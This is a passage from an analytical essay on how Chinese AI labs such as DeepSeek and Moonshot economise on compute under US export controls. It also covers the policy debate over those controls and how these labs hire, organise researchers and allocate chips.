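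V3 was cheap to train mainly because it used few of its parameters on each token. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and scheduling also helped. Such sparse models are harder to run efficiently, and the H800's links were slower than the H100's, yet each of DeepSeek's chips did slightly more useful work per hour than Meta's.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek has since focused on long texts, which coding agents produce in large amounts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that alternates between two kinds of attention. In some layers, it merges each small group of neighbouring tokens into one cache entry and reads only the most relevant entries. In the others, it merges much larger groups and reads every entry. It also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed, since they usually matter most.

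With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token and 10 per cent of the cache that V3.2 needed. A typical 61-layer model with grouped-query attention would need about 250 gigabytes of cache at that length. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that V4 needs about 2 per cent as much cache as a model with grouped-query attention, or about 5 gigabytes.

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's 40 layers are split evenly between an encoder and a decoder. If most input tokens pass only through the encoder, that would explain why the model uses half as many parameters on an input token as on an output token.

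Moonshot has followed a similar path. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion and uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. In most of its layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it processes text. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an experimental Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters.

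Not all the new methods save compute. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. ByteDance researchers had proposed splitting this total into several streams and letting the model mix them, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in deep networks. It fixed this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to one in every row and column, so that mixing can redistribute a signal but not amplify it. Moonshot's K3 improves the same part of the network in a different way, by letting each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Raschka reports that this adds an overhead of about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in running the model, which Moonshot thought was worth it for a slightly better model.

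Both labs have used their compute savings to build larger models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese analysis of its technical report, so it uses more than three times as much compute per token as K2. Outsiders cannot calculate K3's total pretraining compute because Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens, chips or hours it used. The savings have not ended the shortage. When K3 came out in July 2026, demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscribers, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

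### Which methods the controls caused

If export controls caused an invention, it should save something the controls made scarce and be less useful to a lab with unrestricted chips. Few of DeepSeek-V3's methods meet both conditions.

| Method | What it saves | Earlier work | Answer to a limit on the H800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Google, 2017 | No |
| Latent attention | Memory | Google, 2019 and 2023 | No |
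| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | Nvidia and others, 2022 | No |
| Four-server limit | Traffic between servers | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 | Partly |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Several scheduling methods, 2018 to 2023 | Partly |
| Avoiding tensor parallelism in training | Traffic within a server | – | Yes |

The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links inside a server, so methods that save arithmetic or memory are just as useful on either chip. The clearest response to the slower links was to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several chips and makes them exchange results constantly.

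The four-server limit would help at least as much on an H100 as on an H800, although it looks like another response to scarcity. It takes advantage of links inside a server being faster than the network between servers. They are about four times as fast on the H800, and would be about nine times as fast on an H100 with the same network cards. DeepSeek removed the limit in V4, whose software breaks the work into smaller pieces and communicates while it calculates.

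According to DeepSeek's formula for V4-Pro, a chip needs 1 gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations it does a second. An H20 does at most 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it needs 48 gigabytes a second, about what one of DeepSeek's network cards can carry. V4's software therefore suits chips with little computing power and slow links, whether or not DeepSeek designed it for them. But engineering can't replace fast links in every task. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a model like V3 could in theory generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user over an ordinary network, and about 1,200, or 18 times as many, over the links in Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 newer chips.

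The argument that necessity made labs inventive is stronger when it is about the total number of chips. Zhao and colleagues say their network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but policy and regulatory constraints kept it to just over 2,000. An engineer with one-eighth of the chips has good reason to save operations wherever possible. But being small and having less money than Google may be enough to make a lab economise, even without export controls. France's Mistral, which faced no such controls, released an open mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a year before V3.

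DeepSeek's work on Chinese chips is easier to attribute to the export controls. It tested V4's communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and the software made typical serving 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as with standard methods. A lab that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have much less reason to write and test code for Huawei's.

### Whether labs with plenty of chips improve as fast

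Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3 was roughly what people should have expected. By his estimate, the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out less than a year after somewhat better American models, and he allowed another factor of two for the difference in quality. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it cost about an eighth as much to train as those models. Eight times V3's cost is $45 million, and Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

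Amodei runs a competitor and supports the controls, so he had an interest in making V3 look ordinary. Keeping up with the trend is also an achievement for a lab with far fewer chips. But if scarcity greatly increased the rate of invention, V3 should have been well ahead of the trend.

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, Kimi (2026), puts its scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, which came out a year earlier. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of training compute. Researchers estimated a 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023, which also works out at about 2.5-fold a year. Moonshot thus improved at about the historical rate, which is slower than Amodei's estimate. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Moonshot's covers one pair of models from a single lab, while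 the historical trend includes the best methods from the whole field.

The cost of using models has fallen quickly too. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, cite Stanford's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. This was before V3 came out, and the cheapest such model at the end of the period came from Google, which has more compute than almost anyone. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had recently been falling about 13-fold a year. Chinese labs contributed to that trend, but they can't be its only cause.

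Large labs have strong incentives to save compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so a method that cut this by 1 per cent would save $500 million, enough to pay for a large team of engineers. Nvidia, which has little trouble getting chips, used the compressed form of mixture of experts before Moonshot adopted it for K3. Raschka describes the version in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as essentially the same as Moonshot's.

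Chinese labs may still be better at low-level engineering, such as rewriting kernels, the small programs that run on a chip, but this advantage may not last. Moonshot reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation. If models can do this work, labs with the best models and the most chips to run them on should soon do it well.

### Studies of innovation under restrictions

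Jin and colleagues looked for a wider response among Chinese developers by counting forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that someone makes to use or change it. In the weeks around major American policy events, each project related to language models gained an extra 0.143 forks a week from developers in China and 0.012 from developers in the United States. The difference was largest around the controls on chips. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with little compute.

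This fits Hicks's idea that scarcity redirects research. It is weaker evidence that scarcity increases invention, because a fork may be only a copy, and a larger share of papers on efficiency means a smaller share on other topics. The extra 0.143 forks amount to about one per project every seven weeks. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the 2022 controls, and because it did not offer ChatGPT in China, the release would have drawn Chinese developers to open models even without the controls. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim that the controls caused the change.

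Environmental economists have studied a similar question for much longer. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed pollution rules can lead companies to innovations that cover part or all of the cost of compliance. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that such rules can encourage cleaner technology and generally have little effect on competitiveness. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites both works.

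Pollution rules are an imperfect comparison for chip export controls. A company that has to pollute less can still buy whatever its researchers need, and its domestic competitors face the same rule. Export controls take away something researchers use to make discoveries, and they apply to only some competitors. They are therefore more likely to reduce total invention, even if they increase the share that goes into saving compute.

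### Tighter or looser controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls, which Pilz and Khan also favour. The company accepts that Chinese labs innovate under scarcity but thinks their innovations don't make up for the missing compute. Finding a better method takes many experiments, and the method is worth more to a lab with more chips. If DeepSeek publishes a way to halve the cost of training, an American lab with ten times the compute can adopt it and keep its tenfold lead. Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad and deter distillation. It believes these measures could give American labs a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

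Opponents can reply that the United States has controlled chip exports to China since 2022 and that Chinese labs were still only four to eight months behind in early 2026. Anthropic attributes this to talent, distillation and gaps in the controls. Its explanation will be easier to test after February 2027, when the new limits on overseas rental should take full effect. If Washington enforces them and the lag still doesn't grow, Anthropic's case will be much weaker. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers and would gain commercially if they fell further behind.

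Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until late 2026, is the best-known opponent of tighter export controls, which reduce Nvidia's sales. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and others argue that such controls speed up China's move to its own chips and waste an opportunity to keep it dependent on American compute. DeepSeek's software for Huawei chips is the kind of result they mean. Every program that runs well on a Huawei chip makes the next one easier to write, and labs that can't buy from Nvidia become reliable customers for Huawei.

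Anthropic answers that Beijing began its big programmes to support chipmaking years before the export controls. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them, so selling more may not keep China dependent on them. Huawei is currently short of memory and manufacturing capacity, so extra customers can't quickly increase its output, but they can give it and its suppliers a reason to invest.

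Rhodium Group estimated how US policy might change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In its enforcement scenario, Washington acts against smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for the H200.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
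|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Robust enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Huang is completely right, enforcement guarantees fast growth in Chinese chip production and a transactional policy guarantees slow growth. The ratio in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 under either policy. Enforcement would give American labs a larger lead in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with a much stronger chip industry.

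If Chinese production grows slowly under both policies, enforcement changes the 2030 ratio from 5:1 to 17:1. For a given amount of American compute, Chinese labs would have less than a third of what they would otherwise have. In the production function from the previous section, with a = 0.5 and s = 1, they would need to raise their organisational efficiency, A, about 1.8-fold to compensate. Scarcity would have to produce that gain on top of the improvements they would have made anyway. The efficiency gains of V3 and K3 were close to the normal trend, so they give no sign of an effect that large.

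The choice also depends on when a lead in compute matters most. Anthropic expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors, so a lab with a large lead in 2027 or 2028 could keep extending it. Huang expects AI to develop more gradually, which would make the strength of China's chip industry after 2030 more important.

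## How the labs hire, organise and share out compute

The managers of a Chinese lab can't change export controls, but they decide whom to hire, who may use the chips and how long to pursue an unproven idea. Outsiders know most about these decisions at DeepSeek, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained them in interviews in 2023 and 2024 and at a four-hour investor meeting in the first half of 2026, minutes of which leaked in July.

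### DeepSeek's money and recruits

Liang co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that backs DeepSeek and uses computer models to choose its trades. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, he said that large language models had no direct connection with finance, so he had set up a separate company to build them. High-Flyer's research budget paid for it, according to Tan's essay *DeepSeek's Secret to Success* (early 2025). Lab Index's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese press article, adds that Liang briefly met investors in 2023 and proposed a cap on their returns. None of them invested, so for about three years DeepSeek had no outside shareholders who could ask for a product or a profit.

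High-Flyer also supplied chips. ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 interview describes High-Flyer as the only company outside the internet giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in early 2025, so that reserve alone came to nearly 70 chips per employee. A lab with that many can be generous with compute. Its culture developed with plenty of chips for the lab's size, though people often cite DeepSeek as proof that culture matters more than chips.

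Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's staff were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. Nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2 had come back from abroad. According to Lab Index, more than 70 per cent of 172 researchers who worked on DeepSeek's first three generations of models were under 30, and more than 70 per cent had no doctorate.

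Liang said he looked for passion and curiosity, but a headhunter quoted by Tan said that DeepSeek wanted three to five years of experience at most and passed over anyone with more than eight. The company also had a reputation for rejecting people who had won less than gold in programming or mathematics contests, and it offered higher salaries than ByteDance. Some of what looks like the effect of good management may therefore come from hiring very able people, which a competitor with enough money could copy.

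### The Hoover Institution's studies of DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic work, to look up the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. They wrote the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. They extended it to seven papers in a June 2026 update, also for Hoover.

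| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| People named on them | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |
| People named on every paper | 31 | 31 |

More than half of these people had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the 49 in the first study with an American affiliation, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. DeepSeek evidently didn't need to recruit from American labs to build V3 and R1.

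Zegart and Johnston also dispute that the team was inexperienced. The 31 people named on all five papers, whom they call the Key Team, had a median of 501 citations, while the 265 people credited on a report on OpenAI's o1 had a median of 338. However, this compares DeepSeek's most regular contributors with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249. Citations are also a poor measure of the experience people had when they joined, because a successful paper raises the count of everyone who wrote it. The rise to 681 in the update partly reflects citations of DeepSeek's 2025 work.

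The catalogue also seems to confuse people who share a name. It shows Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between China and the United States, although Tan writes that he never studied or worked outside mainland China. It lists an average of 61 publications per author, although most of the group are under 30. The American employers it lists include a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company. Such errors add foreign employers and other people's citations to authors' records, so the true share with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 55 per cent, and the authors are probably less experienced than the data suggest. That would bring the data closer to Liang's description of his staff.

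### Who gets the chips at DeepSeek

In early 2026 the research team had a little over 100 members and only two ranks, Liang and everyone else, according to Lab Index. Three groups of a few dozen people each worked on model architecture, computing infrastructure and data. The boundaries between them were loose, most weekly meetings were open to the other groups, and Liang went to every team's meetings. Nobody clocked in, and managers set no explicit deadlines and held no formal performance reviews. Most people went home between six and seven in the evening. Liang believed that people do good work for six to eight hours a day at most, and that tired people make decisions that waste chips. One careless experiment can occupy hundreds of chips for days, so the shortage of compute may have encouraged the short hours that outsiders attribute to culture.

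Liang told the investors that assigned work should fill no more than half of an employee's time. "No one manages them. No KPIs," he said, as translated by Royle (2026) in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*. (KPIs, or key performance indicators, are numerical targets for staff, and "996" means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, long the norm at Chinese internet companies.) Employees can spend the other half on whatever research interests them, as long as compute is available, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. In 2024 Liang had gone further, saying that anyone could use the training cluster's chips at any time without approval.

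Even a lab that is short of chips can let researchers freely use compute for small experiments, because these use little of it. If 100 researchers each ran twenty trials of a billion-parameter model every week, they would keep 1,000 H200s busy, about 1 per cent of the compute DeepSeek is thought to have today. If each of them also ran one test at 30 billion parameters a week, those tests would use half of DeepSeek's compute, so someone has to choose which ideas to test at larger scale.

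At DeepSeek this person seems to be Liang. He said in 2024 that the company assigns no roles in advance and lets people form teams around problems that interest them, but allocates resources from the top once an idea looks promising. Multi-head latent attention came about this way. A young researcher who was summarising how attention methods had developed thought of designing an alternative, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. DeepSeek-V2, the model that introduced it, needed 93 per cent less cache than the company's previous large model. An AI researcher told the interviewers that most companies would have stopped such a project at the start, because hardly anyone had successfully changed attention on a large scale.

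The account of latent attention describes one success and comes from Liang, the founder of the company that benefited from it. DeepSeek has not said how many other ideas received a team and months of work and then failed. Many failures would show that Liang was willing to take risks, while very few could mean he was lucky or unusually good at choosing ideas. He does know the work first-hand, since in 2024 he was still reading papers and writing code every day.

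The Low Down, a newsletter, translated part of a circulating transcript of the investor meeting. In it, Liang reportedly said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, because the company couldn't afford to buy as much high-quality data as American labs do. He also compared free research to a lucky dip, since anyone can try and nobody knows who will find something good, and said that it needs very few chips. The first small trials do need very few, but the tests that follow them need more. Liang has not confirmed the recording, and he was seeking money from his audience, so he had reason to make the company sound both inventive and cheap to run.

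DeepSeek may also have more hierarchy than two ranks suggest. Its R1 paper listed 18 core contributors separately from 176 others. Zegart and Johnston think the 18 may be a leading group, though the list may only show who did most of the work on that model.

### What outside money may change

The newsletter Sinocism (2026) lists the investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and a state fund for the AI industry 1 billion. On ordinary terms, the investors other than Liang would have received about 7 per cent of the company for their 30 billion yuan, too little to overrule him. They could have more influence after the larger October round.

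The money helped DeepSeek keep its researchers, a problem Liang's management had not solved. Staff had share options, but without outside investors nobody could say what they were worth, while MiniMax and Zhipu had just gone public and their share prices were rising. Several well-known researchers had left. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, reports that Luo Fuli went to the phone maker Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent, Ruan Chong to a self-driving company and Guo Daya, a core author of R1, to ByteDance. There has been hardly any news of departures since the first funding round. Core staff now have options in a company worth more than 500 billion yuan, which gives them a strong reason to stay whatever they think of the culture.

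All four were in the Key Team of 31. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution still found 31 people named on all seven papers, so DeepSeek must have credited people who had already left, and the unchanged count is not evidence that the core team stayed together. Four departures out of 31 in little over a year is a modest loss for a lab whose competitors were all trying to hire its staff.

DeepSeek is also recruiting differently. In June it announced that it would at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) reports that in September the company advertised about 150 posts for engineers with two to ten years of experience and none for researchers. Cui Tianyi, who explained these posts, heads a team that builds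 software for agents, which suggests that the company now has more than two ranks. It was still growing rapidly in late October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).

The old arrangement will be harder to keep as the lab grows, because Liang can attend every team's meetings when there are about 100 researchers, but probably not when there are several hundred. If he appoints managers to decide which ideas get large experiments, they will need a way to judge people, and staff will learn what pleases the managers.

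More customers would also compete with researchers for chips. In 2024 Liang's interviewers described DeepSeek as the only one of seven Chinese start-ups that had stopped trying to pursue both research and commercial products. When an investor asked in 2026 how he would balance pure research against the demands of the capital markets, Liang answered, in The Low Down's translation, "we want it all". He expected a few hundred million dollars of revenue from businesses that year, and said that if technical progress stopped, the company could support itself by selling access to its models. But he has shown some willingness to resist investors. ChinaTalk writes that after the minutes leaked, he was reportedly so angry that he paused the next funding round and postponed plans to go public. The round went ahead in October.

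### Nathan Lambert's visits in May 2026

Nathan Lambert builds open-weight models at Ai2, an American research institute. In spring 2026 he visited most of China's leading AI labs with a group, and he described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He concluded that Chinese labs are set up almost perfectly for fast following, and that their scientists, data and chips look much like those of American labs. He thought the lasting differences lay in how the labs organise people.

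Lambert found that many core contributors at every lab were still students, and that their colleagues treated them as equals. By contrast, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, and interns at Google worry about being kept away from important work. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by another member of the group, adds that the Chinese internships last one or two years and come with full access to data, compute and internal systems. Most of these interns attended Chinese universities and have never studied abroad. Hiring this way gives a lab one or two years of work from people whom an American lab would not yet consider, and lets it keep the best of them.

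Lambert thought students had another advantage because the work keeps changing. In a few years, labs have moved from building larger mixture-of-experts models to reinforcement learning and then to agents. Newcomers have no earlier method to defend and are used to learning a lot quickly.

Lambert also noticed less conflict over credit among the Chinese researchers he met. Researchers in the United States do better if they speak up for their own work, and some hope to become famous. He had heard a story, which he couldn't vouch for, of a lab paying a leading researcher to stop complaining that an idea had been left out of the final model, and he repeated a rumour that this kind of conflict had caused Meta's Llama group to collapse. The Chinese researchers seemed readier to do dull work that improved the model as a whole. Many of them built their own practice environments for reinforcement learning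 because the ones on sale in China were poor. American labs may spend more than $10 million on a single environment.

Students in any country may argue less about credit because they are junior. A 24-year-old intern has little power to insist that a new model include a particular idea. If this explains what Lambert saw, conflict should grow as the interns become senior and other companies start offering them large salaries.

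Lambert cautioned that the habits he admired suit problems already shown to be solvable, and that Chinese researchers have a reputation for doing less work that opens new fields. Leaders at some of the more academic labs told him they wanted to encourage more ambitious research. Others doubted that this could happen soon, because it would require changes to education and to researchers' incentives. He also did not think that culture made up for a lack of hardware. He found that the labs were desperate for more Nvidia chips and that the shortage limited everyone's progress.

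A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied to Lambert under the article on Interconnects. Nobody has confirmed the reader's identity. The reader said that rivalry between Chinese labs is real, if perhaps less dramatic than in the United States, and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. This is a good point, because a lab has reason to look harmonious to a well-known American writer. The reader also agreed that China's engineering culture helps with execution and fast iteration, but doubted that it would be enough to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The reader thought that would also take people who think about society, politics and morality, and said that the engineering mindset and "power" tend to drown out their views in practice.

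Lambert's trip was short. He once visited five companies and a university in 36 hours, and most of his group spoke no Mandarin. The hosts he thanked by name include Moonshot, Zhipu and Qwen but not DeepSeek or ByteDance, so his remarks about those two probably rest on their reputation among competitors. He first attributed researchers' reluctance to discuss the social effects of AI to humility, but soon after publication he added that they had grown up in a system that discourages such debates. His observations of researchers' behaviour, such as students working on the main model, are better evidence than his explanations for it.

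### How these habits could speed up research

A finished model combines many changes to data, architecture and training, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the effects of such changes can overlap. A lab therefore has to leave out some ideas that worked in tests run by the researchers who proposed them. If those researchers accept this, the lab can settle the design and start training, but if they appeal to senior managers, it may lose weeks or include a change that makes the model slower for little benefit.

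Labs also save time when researchers can write the software that runs their ideas efficiently on many chips. In a lab that separates research from engineering, a researcher may have to wait for an engineer. DeepSeek's V3 report listed 148 of its 197 authors under a single heading, "Research & Engineering", and the company's architecture and infrastructure groups work closely together.

Suppose a researcher needs two days to write the code for a change and one day to study the results, and that waiting for an engineer adds five days. A test at 10 billion parameters runs for a day and a half on 256 chips or two weeks on 25. These are the total times for one experiment:

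| | 256 chips | 25 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher waits for an engineer | 9.5 days | 22 days |
| Researcher does the engineering too | 4.5 days | 17 days |
| Same, and the code runs twice as fast | 3.75 days | 10 days |

These delays are invented, so only the pattern matters.

Removing the wait for meetings and approvals makes the lab with 256 chips more than twice as fast, but the lab with 25 chips only 1.3 times as fast, because the smaller lab's researchers spend most of their time waiting for the chips. Faster code helps the smaller lab more, making it 1.7 times as fast and the larger lab only 1.2 times as fast. A lab short of compute therefore gains more from researchers who understand the hardware than from cutting out meetings and approvals. This agrees with Lin Junyang's remark that poor labs have to design their algorithms and infrastructure to fit each other.

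Combining the jobs also leaves researchers less time for research, because they have to rewrite software or label data. A lab with more money might hire specialists for that work. DeepSeek's search for 150 experienced engineers suggests that Liang now wants more specialists.

### ByteDance Seed and Qwen

ByteDance Seed has about ten times DeepSeek's compute and can also spend heavily on staff. *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the chief executive, Liang Rubo, promised staff that pay and incentives would stay at the leading level in all major markets. He also wanted a higher proportion of very able people, which he called "talent density". Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek shows that ByteDance can attract the kind of researcher it wants. It is less clear whether ByteDance pays better than DeepSeek, because Tan reported in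 early 2025 that DeepSeek paid more, and DeepSeek's options have risen a great deal in value since then.

The working day is longer at ByteDance. Lab Index puts engineers' hours there at 70 to 80 a week, the same as at Google and OpenAI. ByteDance also has its own data-labelling teams, according to Interconnects, so its researchers do less labelling themselves. Ten times DeepSeek's compute would not necessarily give each researcher at Seed, ByteDance's AI lab, more to work with. If DeepSeek had 100 researchers and Seed had 1,000, compute per researcher would be the same.

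Tan describes a practice called horse racing, common at Tencent and other large internet companies, in which managers set several people or teams to compete on the same task. This can produce a better app when salaries are the main cost, but in AI research, two teams that test the same idea separately use twice the compute to learn much the same thing.

Qwen's researchers at Alibaba compete with cloud customers for chips. Their leader, Lin Junyang, left in March 2026, and other senior members left at around the same time. Alibaba still released Qwen4-Max in November, so the team could evidently build a large model without Lin. But some of the model's methods probably date from Lin's time, and later models will be a better test of what Alibaba lost.

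People usually write about a lab's culture after its models have succeeded, and then look for the cause in whatever is unusual about the lab. Nobody has similarly studied labs that hired young graduates, set no targets and failed. In early 2025 Tan presented Zhipu as DeepSeek's conventional opposite, because it had state investors and recruited experienced people from companies such as Microsoft and Alibaba. Zhipu has since become one of China's leading labs too.

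## Whether the research culture discourages new directions

The habits that help Chinese labs finish a model quickly may also discourage researchers from trying things that could fail. Nathan Lambert raised this possibility after his visits, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had already gone further in January 2026. He said that Chinese labs were only months behind but had produced no breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, and he blamed mindset more than technology (TechCentral.ie, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has replaced the transformer either, so this is a very high standard, and Hassabis was talking about competitors. Yao Shunyu's criticism is harder to dismiss because he had worked at OpenAI and was now building models in China.

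### Yao Shunyu's argument

At the January summit, Yao was more optimistic than Lin Junyang and thought a Chinese company had quite a high chance of leading the field within three to five years. The obstacles he named were chips, an immature market for business software and, perhaps most importantly, the lack of a culture that embraces risk (EyeShenzhen, 2026).

Yao said that people in China prefer safe problems, which can still be hard. Pretraining, for example, is very hard, but somebody has shown that it works, so a good Chinese team can expect to master it within months. By contrast, nobody knows how to give a model long-term memory or achieve continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training ends. This may not be possible with current methods, and Yao found that few people in China would take on such a problem.

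He also thought Chinese labs paid too much attention to leaderboards. Anthropic's Claude, he said, did not always rank highest in programming, but everyone knew it was among the most usable models.

Yao attributed part of the difference to time. He said that OpenAI had started this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, and that a research group needs years to develop a shared understanding of which problems are worth attempting. If he is right, some of the apparent timidity is inexperience and should fade.

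In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao also said that American labs may differ more from one another than from Chinese labs, and that Chinese labs vary just as much. This weakens any general claim about Chinese research culture, including his own. Only one lab has to take the risk for a new paradigm to emerge, so a country's boldest lab matters more than its average one. Yao still expected the next paradigm to come from OpenAI, although he thought commercial work had made it less innovative.

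Yao still held this view in June. In Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026), a machine-translated conversation with a Tencent executive, he said that China does too little frontier exploration and that Tencent should pay for some even when the outcome is uncertain. But he spent his first months at Tencent mostly on proven work. His team rebuilt the computing infrastructure and improved the data and tests for the Hunyuan 3 model. He also lent his best post-training staff to Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, to win the trust of the product managers. Many of his engineers did not understand that decision at the time. These priorities were sensible for a lab that was behind, and they suggest why even a manager who wants to take more risks may put them off.

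### Liang Wenfeng on imitation

Liang Wenfeng had made a similar criticism in a July 2024 interview. He said that people often described Chinese AI as one or two years behind, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. On this view, estimates of the lag in months don't measure the main problem, because a lab could copy every American advance within a week and still have no ideas of its own.

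Liang blamed 30 years of Chinese companies making money by applying other people's inventions. He said they had treated faster hardware as something that arrived on its own every 18 months, without noticing how many people in the West worked to produce it. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, Chinese investors and large companies thought the gap was too wide to close and chose to build applications. Many start-ups used the architecture of Meta's Llama models. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted a product quickly, but he estimated that Llama was two generations behind the best methods in efficiency.

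Liang did not regard any of this as permanent. He grew up in Guangdong in the 1980s. In the 1990s there were so many ways to make money there that parents told his father, a schoolteacher, that studying was useless. Liang said those parents have since changed their minds. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he predicted that attitudes to original research would change in the same way once people who did it became rich and famous. ChinaTalk reports that Liang is now richer than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so young researchers have the example he wanted. Liang also had a motive to describe his competitors as imitators, because it makes DeepSeek look better, but Yao and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance researcher, say much the same without that motive.

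### A year at ByteDance Seed

Zhang took his doctorate in Los Angeles, joined ByteDance Seed in early 2025 and left about a year later for Peking University. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, he said his team trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The team aimed to win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and Zhang thought his managers wanted the medal mainly for publicity. After the model reached the silver-medal standard that summer, the team had to help make ByteDance's main models better at mathematics, and he began to find the work boring.

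Nobody made the team work very long hours. People arrived at about 10:30 a.m., had two hours free for a midday nap and left by about 9:30 p.m., which Zhang counted as roughly nine hours of work, including dinner. The pressure came from benchmarks, because each team leader was responsible for particular ones and a poor score could harm people's performance reviews. Zhang called the result "benchmaxxing" and said the high scores did not carry over to real use.

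He thought that catching up left Chinese companies no time or resources for more advanced research. ByteDance needed about half a year for a full round of pretraining and post-training, while he had heard a rumour that Google needed three months. The pretraining and post-training teams got the fastest chips, and other teams used H20s. An exploratory team therefore had to wait longer for its results, as well as justify its existence.

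Zhang, a researcher at Peking University, works on algorithms that make models cheaper to run. He said even a 5 per cent improvement would save a company a lot of money, but companies prefer to add more chips. That preference is surprising, because Chinese labs are supposed to be short of chips. He expects companies to try to hire researchers like him once their ideas work, which would leave universities to pay for the ideas that fail.

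Zhang worked on what he called more or less a side project, and he knew about other companies only through friends. He also left because he preferred research, so colleagues who stayed might describe the company more favourably. He attributed the gap between ByteDance and Google to engineering and scale, not to a lack of ingenuity at ByteDance.

### What leaderboards discourage

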